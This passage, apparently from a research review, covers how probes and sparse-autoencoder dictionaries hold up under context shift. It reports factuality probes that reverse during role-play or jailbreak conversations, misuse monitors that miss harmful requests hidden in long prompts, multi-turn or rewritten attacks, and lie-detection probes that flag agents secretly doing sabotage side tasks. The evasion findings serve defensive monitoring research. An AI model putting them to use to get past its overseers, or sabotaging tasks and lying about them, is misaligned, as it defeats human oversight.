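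Among the smaller versions of Gemma 3, the 12B model showed a similar but weaker effect and the 4B model showed little change, possibly because it makes less use of context. In Qwen3-14B, the opposite-day prompt reversed the probes for factuality and ethics. However, the model answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly even without earlier text, so the researchers could not test whether a conversation reversed its answers.

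These experiments show that complete reversals can happen, but not how often. Each conversation needs its own questions, so the study covers only a few conversations, and the main ones involve role-play or a jailbreak. An ordinary request, such as for help with a spreadsheet, may not cause a reversal. The risk is greatest in conversations where the model's answers have already become unreliable, which are the ones a factuality monitor would most need to catch.

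### Steering after a long conversation

Earlier text can also change the effect of an intervention. The factuality probe reads activations after the answer, too late to influence it, so Lampinen and colleagues used activations at the token just before the answer to train another direction that predicts whether the correct answer is "yes". Without earlier text, adding this direction to Gemma's activations made "yes" more likely, whatever the question. After the chakras conversation, adding it made "no" more likely on the chakras questions.

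The consciousness conversation reversed the factuality probe but not the effect of steering. An intervention that works in one long conversation can therefore fail in another. The two experiments used different directions at different tokens, so the steering result does not show that the factuality probe's direction has any causal role.

### Two readings of a reversed probe

One explanation for a negative margin is that the direction no longer represents factuality in that context, so the probe's output is wrong about what the model represents. The other is that the model now treats the false claim as true within the role it is playing, and the probe's output is correct. Lampinen and colleagues consider role-play a good explanation of their results and prefer it to a deeper change in the model's beliefs. The rapid switching during the scripted argument supports this view, but they have not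 identified the mechanism.

The margin for generic questions stayed stable, which is evidence that the direction had not completely lost its meaning. Gemma's answers also reversed along with the margin, as expected if the model treated the claims as true within its role. The probe's training did not guarantee this agreement, because the opposite-day examples trained the probe to favour true answers that the model would not have given.

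However, the direction may measure how well an answer fits what the assistant has said so far. It would then work on generic questions, which nothing in the conversation contradicts, and reverse on the conversation's topic. Training on opposite day makes this less likely, but that training covers only one kind of exception. Adding criticism at the end of the chakras conversation also lowered the margin on generic questions without making the answers noticeably worse, which suggests that the probe responds to more than the model's view of a fact.

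A better test would ask questions that do not mention the false claim but whose answers depend on it. After the chakras conversation, for example, researchers could ask the model for a treatment plan for a broken leg. If the plan relied on chakras, the model would be using the claim as a fact, and the probe would be correctly detecting this. If the plan were medically sound, the probe would more likely be tracking agreement with the conversation.

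Researchers could also train a new probe on true and false answers from many role-play conversations and test it on a held-out conversation. If it worked there, that would show that the model still represents the facts along some direction, and that the original probe had measured something else. Refitting on a single conversation would not be enough, because the regression could just reverse the old direction. To test whether the probe's direction affects the model's later behavior, researchers could change activations along it just after an answer and check whether the model then defends or retracts that answer.

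The two readings require different fixes. A lie detector is meant to flag statements that the model represents as false. If the direction's meaning has changed, the detector will miss lies and flag true statements, and its developer needs training data from long conversations. If the model treats the claim as true within its role, the detector is working as intended, but a statement it doesn't flag may still be false. Catching that error would require a fact-checker that doesn't depend on the model's current role. On either reading, the user gets no warning when the model asserts something false in such a conversation.

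### Words read alone and in sentences

Context can weaken a probe even without role-play, and the effect depends strongly on the layer. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied how models assemble words that are split into several tokens. Llama 2 7B normally receives "table" as one token, but the researchers could also split it into "ta" and "ble". They counted the assembly as successful if, near the last layer, the activation at the final piece closely matched that of the intact word.

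This measure reflects a difference in the model's behaviour. For the fifth of split words with the closest match, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% for the fifth with the poorest match. When the researchers split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", the model predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

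Busigin and Pinter built a probe from the difference between the average activations of these two groups. At layer 2, a probe trained on isolated words had an AUROC of 0.94 on other isolated words and 0.91 on unseen words within Wikipedia sentences. Across 12 models, placing the words in sentences lowered AUROC by at most 0.04 at the corresponding early layer. AUROC would probably be lower over all words, since the researchers left out the middle 60%, where success is least clear.

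In deeper layers, the probe trained on isolated words got worse on sentences in every model, with AUROC falling below 0.7 in three models but staying above 0.8 in two others. Probes trained on words in sentences remained accurate at those depths, so the information was still there but along a different direction. Busigin and Pinter attribute the better transfer in early layers to the final token of a word not yet containing much information from the preceding text. A developer could therefore prefer early layers for properties that are readable there, but Lampinen and colleagues could not reliably read factuality in roughly the first third of Gemma's layers.

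### Meanings that the context supplies

Context can also give familiar words new relations to one another. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" at random on a grid and generated text by repeatedly moving from one word to a random neighbour. Llama-3.1-8B received only the resulting list and had to predict a neighbour of the last word. The researchers averaged each word's activations over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the two dimensions along which the averages varied most. With enough text, the plotted words formed a grid like the original.

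To measure this change, they used Dirichlet energy, which is low when words that are neighbours on the grid have similar activations:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

Here $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. For example, if "apple", "car" and "bird" form a chain in that order and their activations lie on a line at 0, 3 and 1, the two links have squared lengths of 9 and 4. The sum counts each link in both directions, so the energy is 26. If the activations move to 0, 1 and 2, the energy falls to 4. The energy would also fall if all words had the same activation, in which case it would be zero, but the plots and a check with rescaled activations ruled this out.

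In the experiments, the energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly. Remembering which words had already appeared could not explain this rise.

Days of the week, which already form a ring in the model's activations, showed a different pattern. Park and colleagues shuffled the days into a new ring and generated text from it. The usual order remained in the two largest dimensions of variation, while the new order appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model's predictions still followed the new order. A probe for the usual order might therefore give a stable reading even though the model's predictions no longer followed that order, which is the opposite problem to a reversed probe.

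Such changes do not require very long inputs. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) used walks among 36 words, in which only some words were permitted to follow each other, and compared contexts of 64 to 1,024 tokens. As the context grew, the model increasingly favoured permitted next words over forbidden ones, and its activations varied along fewer effective dimensions. Public dictionaries are trained and scored at similar lengths, so activations can differ from those a dictionary was trained on even within its intended context length.

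A model may have limited use for a new arrangement even when researchers can read it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reproduced the reorganisation and tested whether models could use it, both immediately and after an intervening instruction. The models had difficulty doing so. Random walks are also very different from what users type, though Lampinen and colleagues note that the effects they found arose faster and from much more natural text.

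### Dictionaries and the passage of time

Standard dictionary training ignores the order of tokens. The encoder processes each activation separately, and Lieberum and colleagues shuffled activations in groups of about a million before training Gemma Scope. Each activation contains information about earlier text, but the loss does not depend on how activations change from one token to the next. Researchers also give each latent a single label and apply it at every position. According to Lampinen and colleagues, *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main interpretability methods neglect how activations change over time. Lampinen and colleagues agree, and warn against assuming that a latent keeps the same meaning throughout a sequence.

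Reconstruction scores would not reveal such a change in meaning. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for answers the model represents as true and another for answers it represents as false. If a conversation causes false answers to activate the "true" latent, the dictionary can reconstruct the activations as accurately as before, but a researcher relying on that latent would wrongly conclude that the answers are correct.

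*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a dictionary that takes order into account. It adds about 20 active latents at each token and carries earlier activity forward, learning from reconstruction how long each latent should persist. This leaves more latents active per token than in a standard dictionary, which could give it an unfair advantage. However, its reconstruction quality held up when the researchers limited every design to the same number of its strongest latents, so it did not depend on the extra ones. The design should help represent topics that last for many sentences, but it would not by itself prevent a reversal like the one in Gemma, because a persistent latent can still change meaning.

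In Gemma Scope, how reconstruction error changes with position within the training length depends on which part of the model the dictionary reconstructs. For the residual stream, the error rises steeply at early positions, as described earlier. For attention outputs, it is nearly flat after 100 tokens. For MLP outputs, it peaks at about the tenth token and then falls slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention draws on distant text while MLP layers mostly process local patterns. Their measurements of added prediction loss were too noisy to show a clear effect of position.

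*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) also found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, and suggests that their activations contain more features. The first token is an exception, with very low error relative to the size of its activation, but that activation is usually more than ten times as large as the others. At layers where this is so, replacing the first token's activation with its reconstruction damages the model's predictions more than doing so at other positions, probably because other tokens rely on the first one when there is nothing useful to attend to.

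Token position had little effect on reconstruction in *AdaptiveK* (2025), which varies the number of active latents with the complexity of the text. Scores differed by less than 5% across positions, but all of these positions were within the 1,024-token length used for training. The forum post *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* reports that average latent activity in GPT-2 small rises and falls in waves along the sequence. The waves disappeared when the researcher shuffled or removed the model's position signals, so some latent activity can reflect a token's position rather than its meaning.

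In Llama Scope, He and colleagues tested their dictionaries on contexts longer than those used in training and found a mild decline in quality over 8,192 tokens. The long documents came from a different collection than the training data, which may explain part of the decline. The researchers expect that a little further training on long text would improve the dictionaries, but they did not try it.

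This result is weak evidence about much longer inputs or about conversations in which the model takes on a role. It also does not rule out other failures on long inputs, such as a misuse monitor missing an attack in a very long prompt. A more informative test would score dictionaries at different positions in long conversations and check whether labels based on short passages still describe what activates the same latents near the end of those conversations.

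## Misuse monitors tested on long, multi-turn and jailbreak inputs

The inputs in the experiments so far rarely exceed 16,000 tokens, but a misuse monitor for a commercial model may have to find one harmful request in a prompt of a million tokens. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (January 2026) is the published test closest to those conditions. In it, Google DeepMind researchers trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has deployed probes informed by this work in public versions of Gemini. The study measured error rates on prepared test sets rather than in live use, but some of the harmless prompts were sampled from real traffic, with personal information removed.

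Cyber misuse is hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions, and both kinds of request resemble ordinary programming. The probes use only the prompt's activations at a layer halfway through the model.

### Training, threshold and test data

The researchers trained on short prompts and a few conversations. They left out long prompts because training on them is expensive.

| Kind of prompt | Training | Choosing the threshold | Test |
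|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless: ordinary short requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Harmless: short questions about security | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless: conversations about security | yes | no | yes |
| Harmless: long coding prompts | no | no | yes |
| Attack: short requests | yes | yes | yes |
| Attack: conversations that become malicious | yes | no | yes |
| Attack: long prompts | no | no | yes |
| Attack: known jailbreaks | no | no | yes |
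| Attack: requests rewritten by another model | no | no | yes |

The data differed even for the kinds of prompt that appear in all three columns. The ordinary traffic used for training came from one Google product, and the traffic used to set the threshold and run the test came from another. The threshold set contained no coding requests, while the test set contained only coding requests. The training set had only 3,175 prompts, 41 of them multi-turn.

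The researchers chose the threshold $\tau$ that minimised a weighted average of the error rates $e_i$ on the threshold set:

$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \frac{\sum_i w_i\,e_i(\tau)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weights are 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions. The threshold set contained only ordinary requests and short attacks, so only the first two weights applied, and one extra percentage point of false alarms counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. A threshold with 0.5% false alarms and 10% missed attacks scores (50 × 0.5 + 5 × 10)/55 = 1.4%, which is better than the 1.8% for a lower threshold with 1.5% false alarms and 5% missed attacks. Long prompts did not influence the choice of threshold, so the test measures how well both the probe and its threshold transfer.

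The researchers built each long prompt by combining one short request with several code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, all the evidence of harm is in the short request, surrounded by irrelevant code, so they don't test how monitors handle a real project whose purpose becomes clear only gradually.

### How averaging hides a short request

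A probe scores each token, then combines these scores into one for the whole prompt, a step called pooling. The simplest method is to take the mean. Suppose a probe gives +4 to each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request and −1 to every other token, and flags a prompt if its mean is above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the mean is (50 × 4 − 50 × 1)/100 = 1.5, so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same 50 tokens still score +4, but the other tokens outnumber them so heavily that the mean is about −0.9997, and the probe misses the request.

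An attention probe replaces the plain mean with a weighted mean and learns which tokens to weight more. This delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it. If each harmful token has 400 times the weight of any other token, the harmful request gets 99.8% of the total weight in the short prompt but only 2.2% in the long one. The long prompt's pooled score is then 0.022 × 4 − 0.978 × 1, or about −0.9.

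The researchers' solution was to compute a weighted average within each window of ten consecutive tokens and keep the highest:

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j} \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \bar{v}_t$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is its attention weight. In the example, any window inside the harmful request has an average of 4, however long the rest of the prompt is. The test results show the expected pattern:

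| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention, maximum over windows | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The first three probes differ by about five percentage points on short attacks, which is a poor guide to their difference on long ones. Scores on a set of public classification tasks, with no shift between training and test data, would have been even more misleading. The standard attention probe had a median AUROC of 0.983 on those tasks, and the window version had 0.979. A developer who relied on these scores would have chosen the standard probe, which misses seven in eight long attacks.

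Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because their activations do not fit in the training hardware's memory. Its gain over the window probe is uncertain. Most of the percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, which would mean the last two rows differ by only about four missed attacks.

### The price of taking the maximum

When a monitor uses the maximum score across windows, longer harmless prompts are more likely to cause false alarms. Suppose one harmless window in 100,000 scores above the threshold, and windows are independent. A harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens, with 100 non-overlapping windows, causes a false alarm 0.1% of the time. One of 900,000 tokens, with 90,000 windows, causes a false alarm 59% of the time ($1 - 0.99999^{90{,}000}$). A threshold that works well on short prompts can therefore be far too low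 for long ones.

The clearest evidence for this trade-off comes from two linear probes trained in the same way. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, had proposed training a probe on the mean over tokens and then changing the pooling when the probe is in use. At each token, the monitor updates a moving average, giving half the weight to the new token's score $s_t$ and half to the previous average:

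$$m_t = 0.5\,s_t + 0.5\,m_{t-1}$$

The final score is the highest value that $m_t$ reaches. The last five tokens carry 97% of the weight in each average, so this method also acts as a maximum over short stretches of text. In the Gemini test, it reduced the share of long attacks missed from 99.13% to 1.73%, but raised the false alarm rate on long harmless prompts from 0.5% to 13.55%.

The next table covers the other shifts. For comparison, it includes Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the prompt as text and judges whether it is harmful. AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly edits a program to improve its score, designed a probe.

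| Classifier | False alarms, long harmless prompts | False alarms, harmless security conversations | Missed, multi-turn attacks | Missed, known jailbreaks | Missed, rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.5% | 8.2% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear, maximum of moving average | 13.6% | 75.4% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 3.3% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Attention, single-token maximum at test | 44.0% | 70.5% | 2.7% | 0.8% | 3.9% |
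| Attention, maximum over windows | 1.2% | 11.5% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 4.9% | 29.3% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Designed by AlphaEvolve | 1.7% | 6.6% | 32.1% | 11.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 0.7% | 19.7% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

No classifier is best in every column. The probe that misses the fewest attacks in the last three columns also flags 44% of long harmless prompts and 70% of harmless security conversations, which makes it unusable for blocking requests. The percentages for the security conversations are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test set contains only 61 of them. If so, rates of 3.3% and 11.5% correspond to two and seven false alarms.

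A probe can take maxima and still raise few false alarms. The window probe used the same pooling in training and in the test, and its false alarm rate on long prompts stayed near 1%. When it was scored by single-token maxima instead, the rate was 1.85%, compared with 44% for a probe trained with ordinary attention. Training for a maximum therefore seems to help, perhaps because it penalises isolated high scores on harmless text. It does not help reliably, since a design trained with single-token maxima and 20 attention heads flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

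The results of AlphaEvolve's probe are weaker evidence of transfer from short prompts to long ones than they appear. The final training data contained no long prompts, but the automated search used some to decide which designs to keep.

Weighting can also hide a near-total failure on long attacks. The researchers raised the weight on missed attacks from 1 to 5 because thresholds chosen with the lower weight let far too many attacks through. With a weight of 1, the standard attention probe had a combined test error of 0.94%, lower than the 1.32% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet it missed 92% of long attacks, compared with 6% for Flash.

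### Conversations and rewritten attacks

Better pooling did not solve the problem of detecting multi-turn attacks. The window probe missed 26% of them, three times its miss rate on short attacks, and training on long prompts did not help. In these synthetic conversations, the malicious purpose becomes clear only over several turns, so no single passage has to look alarming. The harmless conversations develop in the same way but never become malicious, and probes that caught nearly all the attacks also flagged most of these harmless conversations. The probes had only 41 multi-turn training examples from which to learn the difference, and the study does not show how much they would improve with more.

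Short attacks with known jailbreaks applied were easier for most of the designs to detect. The linear probe missed 70% of them with mean pooling and 3% with moving-average pooling, so the choice of pooling mattered even without long inputs.

The monitors still missed many attacks that another model had rewritten. To exclude rewrites that had become harmless, the researchers used an automated judge to compare Gemini's response with the response that a version without safety training gave to the original request. The window probe missed 42% of the rewritten attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 34%. Because even a capable model reading the full text often failed, these misses are unlikely to come only from a fault in the probes.

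An attacker can also try more than once. In one experiment, a single rewrite got past the monitor and produced a harmful response 26% of the time. If attempts were independent and all requests equally difficult, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 95% of the time. Requests differ in difficulty, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 26%. The researchers say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

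They recommend combining a probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8% of prompts in the best arrangement, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either classifier alone, at about one fiftieth of the inference cost of using Flash for everything, but the error bars are wide and they chose the best arrangement using the test data.

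### Anthropic's probe-based classifiers

Anthropic has published tests of similar monitors meant to detect requests for help with weapons. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes for Claude 3 Sonnet on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. They tested the probes on about 4,000 attacks made from a fixed set of dangerous questions and 2,500 that people had written to defeat an earlier defence.

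Averaging over all tokens also worked poorly. The mean-pooled probe did worse than the smallest separate classifier tested, which needed about 0.6% of the main model's computation. The moving-average probe did better than a classifier needing 2% and worse than one needing 9%. The probe needs almost no extra computation because it uses activations the main model has already produced.

The people who wrote these attacks were targeting a different Claude model and did not know about this type of monitor, so Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that the probes could be less robust to a direct attack. They also point out that if a probe is the first stage of a larger system, an attacker who gets it to confidently classify a prompt as harmless can keep that prompt from reaching the stronger second stage.

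Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that received direct attacks. A linear probe checks every exchange between user and model, and passes suspicious ones to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. Unlike the Gemini probes, these also read the model's reply as it appears. During training, the system averages the probe's scores over the last $M$ tokens:

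$$\bar{z}_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\left(w \cdot x_{t-k} + b\right)$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, or the concatenated activations from several layers. One accidental high score then has little effect, but a run of high scores still does. The training loss also gives more weight to the tokens most relevant to the decision, so the probe can score the beginning of an exchange as harmless even if the exchange later becomes harmful. Pooling is therefore part of training, as in Google DeepMind's window probe.

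The system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a test where it could not block anything. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, this is a good estimate of the false positive rate in use. It does not measure how many attacks the system missed, because nobody has labels for the traffic it did not flag.

In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version of Anthropic's defence raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of the new system, reports an added cost of about 1%.

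Probes are probably not the reason for the lower false alarm rate, because the conference abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.036% for what appears to be an earlier two-stage system without probes. The clearer benefit of probes is reduced computation, since the system with probes needed about an eighth as much as the two-stage version without them.

In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system that includes probes, nobody found an attack that drew answers to all eight target questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. This is the strongest published evidence that a monitor containing probes can withstand people trying to defeat it, but it is weaker evidence about the probe alone because it comes from testing the whole system. Whether an attack is found also depends on who is trying. Participants in the paid programme also found no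 such attack on the two-stage system without probes, but experts outside the programme later found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues also tested how much of a conversation a monitor should see. Their earlier defence checked prompts and replies separately, and attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. A classifier that read each reply together with its prompt had 2 in 226,000 queries, less than half the rate. With only two vulnerabilities, the difference could be due to chance, but a reasonable explanation is that some replies look harmless until one reads the request they answer.

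### Harmful-prompt probes on unseen datasets

Independent researchers have tested simpler probes on short public prompts, and most found worse transfer than Smith and colleagues did with their harmful-intent probe. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) reported the most pessimistic results in *False Sense of Security*. They trained classifiers on the last token's activation in seven chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary instructions.

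The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but caught only 0% to 43% of harmful requests from two unseen collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. Larger models did no better. The classifiers still correctly labelled 79% to 95% of prompts from an unseen harmless collection, so their main failure was to treat unfamiliar harmful requests as harmless.

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested what the classifiers had learned by replacing the harmful content of the malicious prompts with something innocent and keeping the sentence structure. The classifiers labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts harmless. When GPT-4o reworded the innocent prompts, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, so the classifiers had relied heavily on phrasing. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as a question about killing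 a computer process.

Smith and colleagues included jailbreaks and harmless prompts that looked dangerous in their training data, which discouraged the shortcuts that worked on these narrower datasets. This may explain much of the difference between an AUROC above 0.999 and a probe that misses most attacks, although the test sets also differed.

Probes trained on varied data can still do worse on datasets they weren't trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets totaling 105,000 prompts and tested a linear probe in two ways. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 on random held-out prompts from the same datasets, but 0.912 when Fomin held out one whole dataset at a time. Across four models, the drop was between 0.080 and 0.165.

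In Fomin's collection, six datasets contained only attacks and five only harmless prompts. A probe could therefore often get the label right by recognising the dataset, and a separate classifier identified the dataset from dictionary latents 96.6% of the time. To find latents that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared each latent's coefficient $w_j$ in the full classifier with its coefficient $w_j^{(-i)}$ after removing dataset $i$:

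$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

Retention is the fraction of a latent's coefficient that remains when one dataset is left out, so a fall from 2.0 to 0.2 gives a retention of 0.1. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the top latents were shortcuts. A classifier on latents had an AUROC of 0.838 on held-out datasets and transferred worse than the plain probe. Standard corrections, such as reweighting examples or removing directions that identify the dataset, did not close the gap. The shortcuts may therefore be a symptom of poor transfer and only part of its cause.

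### Separating a pooling fault from a moved representation

A probe can fail on new inputs because the model represents harm along a different direction there, or because the probe finds the right tokens but pools their scores badly. For the long Gemini prompts, the evidence clearly points to pooling. The linear probe learned its direction from short prompts and conversations, yet changing the pooling rule reduced the share of long attacks it missed from 99% to under 2%. If harmful requests had moved to an unrelated direction in long prompts, this change could not have recovered nearly all of them while leaving 86% of long harmless prompts unflagged. The researchers selected the starting point and threshold separately for each pooling rule, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

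This conclusion applies to a short request placed among code. It does not conflict with the factuality probe's reversal in Gemma 3, where earlier conversation changed the meaning of what followed.

The choice of pooling method matters much less on short prompts from new sources. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested several probe designs on nine attack datasets, holding out one at a time. On Llama-3.1-8B, average AUROC was 0.920 with mean pooling, 0.928 with attention pooling and 0.929 with max pooling. On Gemma-4-12B, it was 0.909, 0.936 and 0.908. All three methods still do worse on new datasets, so something other than dilution must be responsible.

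David and Fomin then tested directly whether the representation of harm changes with the source of the attacks. For each source, they subtracted the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on attacks, using the activation that a single-token probe would read. In Gemma, the directions for different sources were nearly unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. A direction computed from all sources but one separated the remaining source's attacks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of only 0.74, compared with 0.93 in Llama and 0.96 in Qwen3.5-9B. Of the three models, only Gemma had a direction of harm that varied strongly with the source.

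Even in Gemma, the problem depended on which position the probe read. David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input, and trained the probe at the end of that instruction. The system discards the instruction before the model replies, so the reply does not change. There, the directions for different sources had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, and the transfer AUROC rose to 0.93. The model evidently had the information needed for a common direction but did not represent it that way at the original position.

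The table averages the results of single-token probes over the nine held-out datasets.

| Model | AUROC, no instruction | AUROC, with instruction | Attacks caught at 1% false positives, no instruction | Attacks caught, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 31% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.92 | 0.95 | 18% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.94 | 0.95 | 30% | 35% |

All the AUROCs are at least 0.90, but without the instruction the probes missed more than two thirds of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Results also varied widely between datasets. With the instruction, the Llama probe caught 94% of AdvBench and 31% of two collections of prompt injections, which try to make a model follow instructions hidden in other text or override its existing ones. Llama's directions were already well aligned without the instruction, so a shift in the representation cannot explain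 most of its misses. The probe more likely missed attacks because it relied on accidental cues, although the experiment does not test this.

Instructing Llama to label the input "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, improved AUROC about as much as instructing it to answer "malicious" or "benign". But the share of attacks caught at a 1% false positive rate fell by 8 percentage points with the meaningless labels and rose by 20 with the meaningful ones.

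For multi-turn attacks, neither explanation has clear support. Changing the pooling of the linear Gemini probe reduced misses from 63% to 5% but raised false alarms on harmless conversations from 8% to 75%, so the change may have mostly made the probe flag more conversations of both kinds. Refitting a probe on many conversations and testing it on others would show whether a new direction separates attacks from harmless conversations. David and Fomin use only single-turn, chat-style prompts and describe extension to conversations and tool-call transcripts as conjecture.

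## Probes and dictionaries tested on agent transcripts

Agent transcripts combine most of the changes described so far, including those in format, length and authorship. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, tested whether probes trained mainly on simple conversations written by other models still work on such transcripts. The researchers gave agents an ordinary task and, in some runs, secret instructions to do a side task that the user had not asked for. The probes had to detect when an agent started the side task.

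### Turning sabotage into a false statement

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes to detect false statements rather than harmful actions. A reply contains a *knowing falsehood* if it makes at least one statement that the model believes to be false. The definition does not require an intent to deceive, and it excludes misleading but true statements.

Nobody can directly observe what a model believes, so the training data consists of contextual falsehoods, which contradict something earlier in the transcript or, in some cases, a well-known fact. If a tool's output shows that a test failed and the assistant then claims it passed, researchers can label the claim from the transcript alone, whichever model wrote it. All other knowing falsehoods are called introspective, and researchers need separate evidence of what a particular model believes to label them.

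Because the labels don't depend on the model, the same data can train probes for many models. The dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 families. About three quarters come from existing datasets, to which the researchers added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. Another 18% come from models that played deception games, took on dishonest personas, or were told or pressured to lie. Nearly all the text is off-policy, meaning that the tested models didn't generate it. A check by a stronger model suggested that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

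Earlier studies found that off-policy text makes poor training data for lie detectors. Contextual falsehoods may be an exception, because any competent model can detect that a reply contradicts the transcript, even if it would never have written that reply.

To apply such a probe to an agent, the monitor adds a question after each tool call, for example "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" It then runs the agent's model on the transcript twice, once with "No." already filled in as the reply and once with "Yes." If the agent has worked on the side task, "No." is the false answer. The monitor compares the probe's scores $s$ for the two replies:

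$$\text{contrast} = s(\text{No}) - s(\text{Yes})$$

Subtracting the "Yes" score from the "No" score removes whatever the surrounding text adds to both. Suppose an honest step in a long error log scores 0.5 for "No" and 0.9 for "Yes", while a sabotage step in an ordinary document scores 0.5 for "No" and 0.1 for "Yes". The "No" scores are identical, but the contrast is −0.4 for the honest step and 0.4 for the sabotage step.

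This procedure probably explains much of the transfer. Most of the training examples end with the same kind of question and short reply, and the probes read only the tokens of that final exchange or its last token. The agent's own model relates the exchange to thousands of earlier tokens. David and Fomin's added instruction improved transfer between attack datasets in a similar way. The results below are therefore evidence that a probe fitted on chats can monitor an agent when the monitor ends the transcript in a familiar format, but much weaker evidence that the same probe can read raw tool calls.

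The researchers compared four probe designs. Two read only the last token and average the results of separate probes at six layers. The probes are linear in one design and small neural networks in the other. The remaining two designs read all the tokens of the final exchange at six layers together. One, called EFC, summarises the averages and covariances of the activations, and the other, the axial probe, is a small transformer with about 7 million parameters.

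### Results on two sets of agent tasks

SHADE-Arena and BashArena are benchmarks for agent sabotage and its detection. SHADE-Arena covers office work and personal errands, and BashArena covers programming and system administration. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran each of 14 SHADE-Arena scenarios 25 times honestly and 25 times with a side task. They ran each of 628 BashArena tasks once honestly and once with each of four side tasks.

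A language model judged which steps served the side task. Every step from the first such step onwards counts as positive. Earlier steps and all steps of the honest runs count as negative. These earlier steps are a useful control because the agent has received its secret instructions but has not yet acted on them. They make up about a third of the negative steps in the SHADE-Arena runs of Qwen3.5-397B, the largest Qwen model tested.

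The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena and 98.0% on BashArena. The strongest text monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning had 97.7% and 97.6%. These small gaps in AUROC again understate the practical difference. On the BashArena steps of Qwen3.5-397B that both detectors scored, the EFC probe caught 73% of positive steps at a 1% false positive rate, while Claude Haiku 5.5, the text monitor with an AUROC of 97.6%, caught 35%.

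The size and even the direction of the difference depend on the threshold. The table shows the share of positive SHADE-Arena steps caught by the probe that did best at a 1% false positive rate and by two commercial models that read the text.

| Agent (probe) | Probe at 1% | GPT-6.1 Sol at 1% | Probe at 5% | GPT-6.1 Sol at 5% | Claude Haiku 5.5 at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B (EFC) | 73% | 0% | 94% | 77% | 73% |
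| Nemotron-3 Ultra (linear) | 46% | 0% | 79% | 85% | 89% |
| Kimi K3 (EFC) | 65% | 65% | 89% | 92% | 85% |

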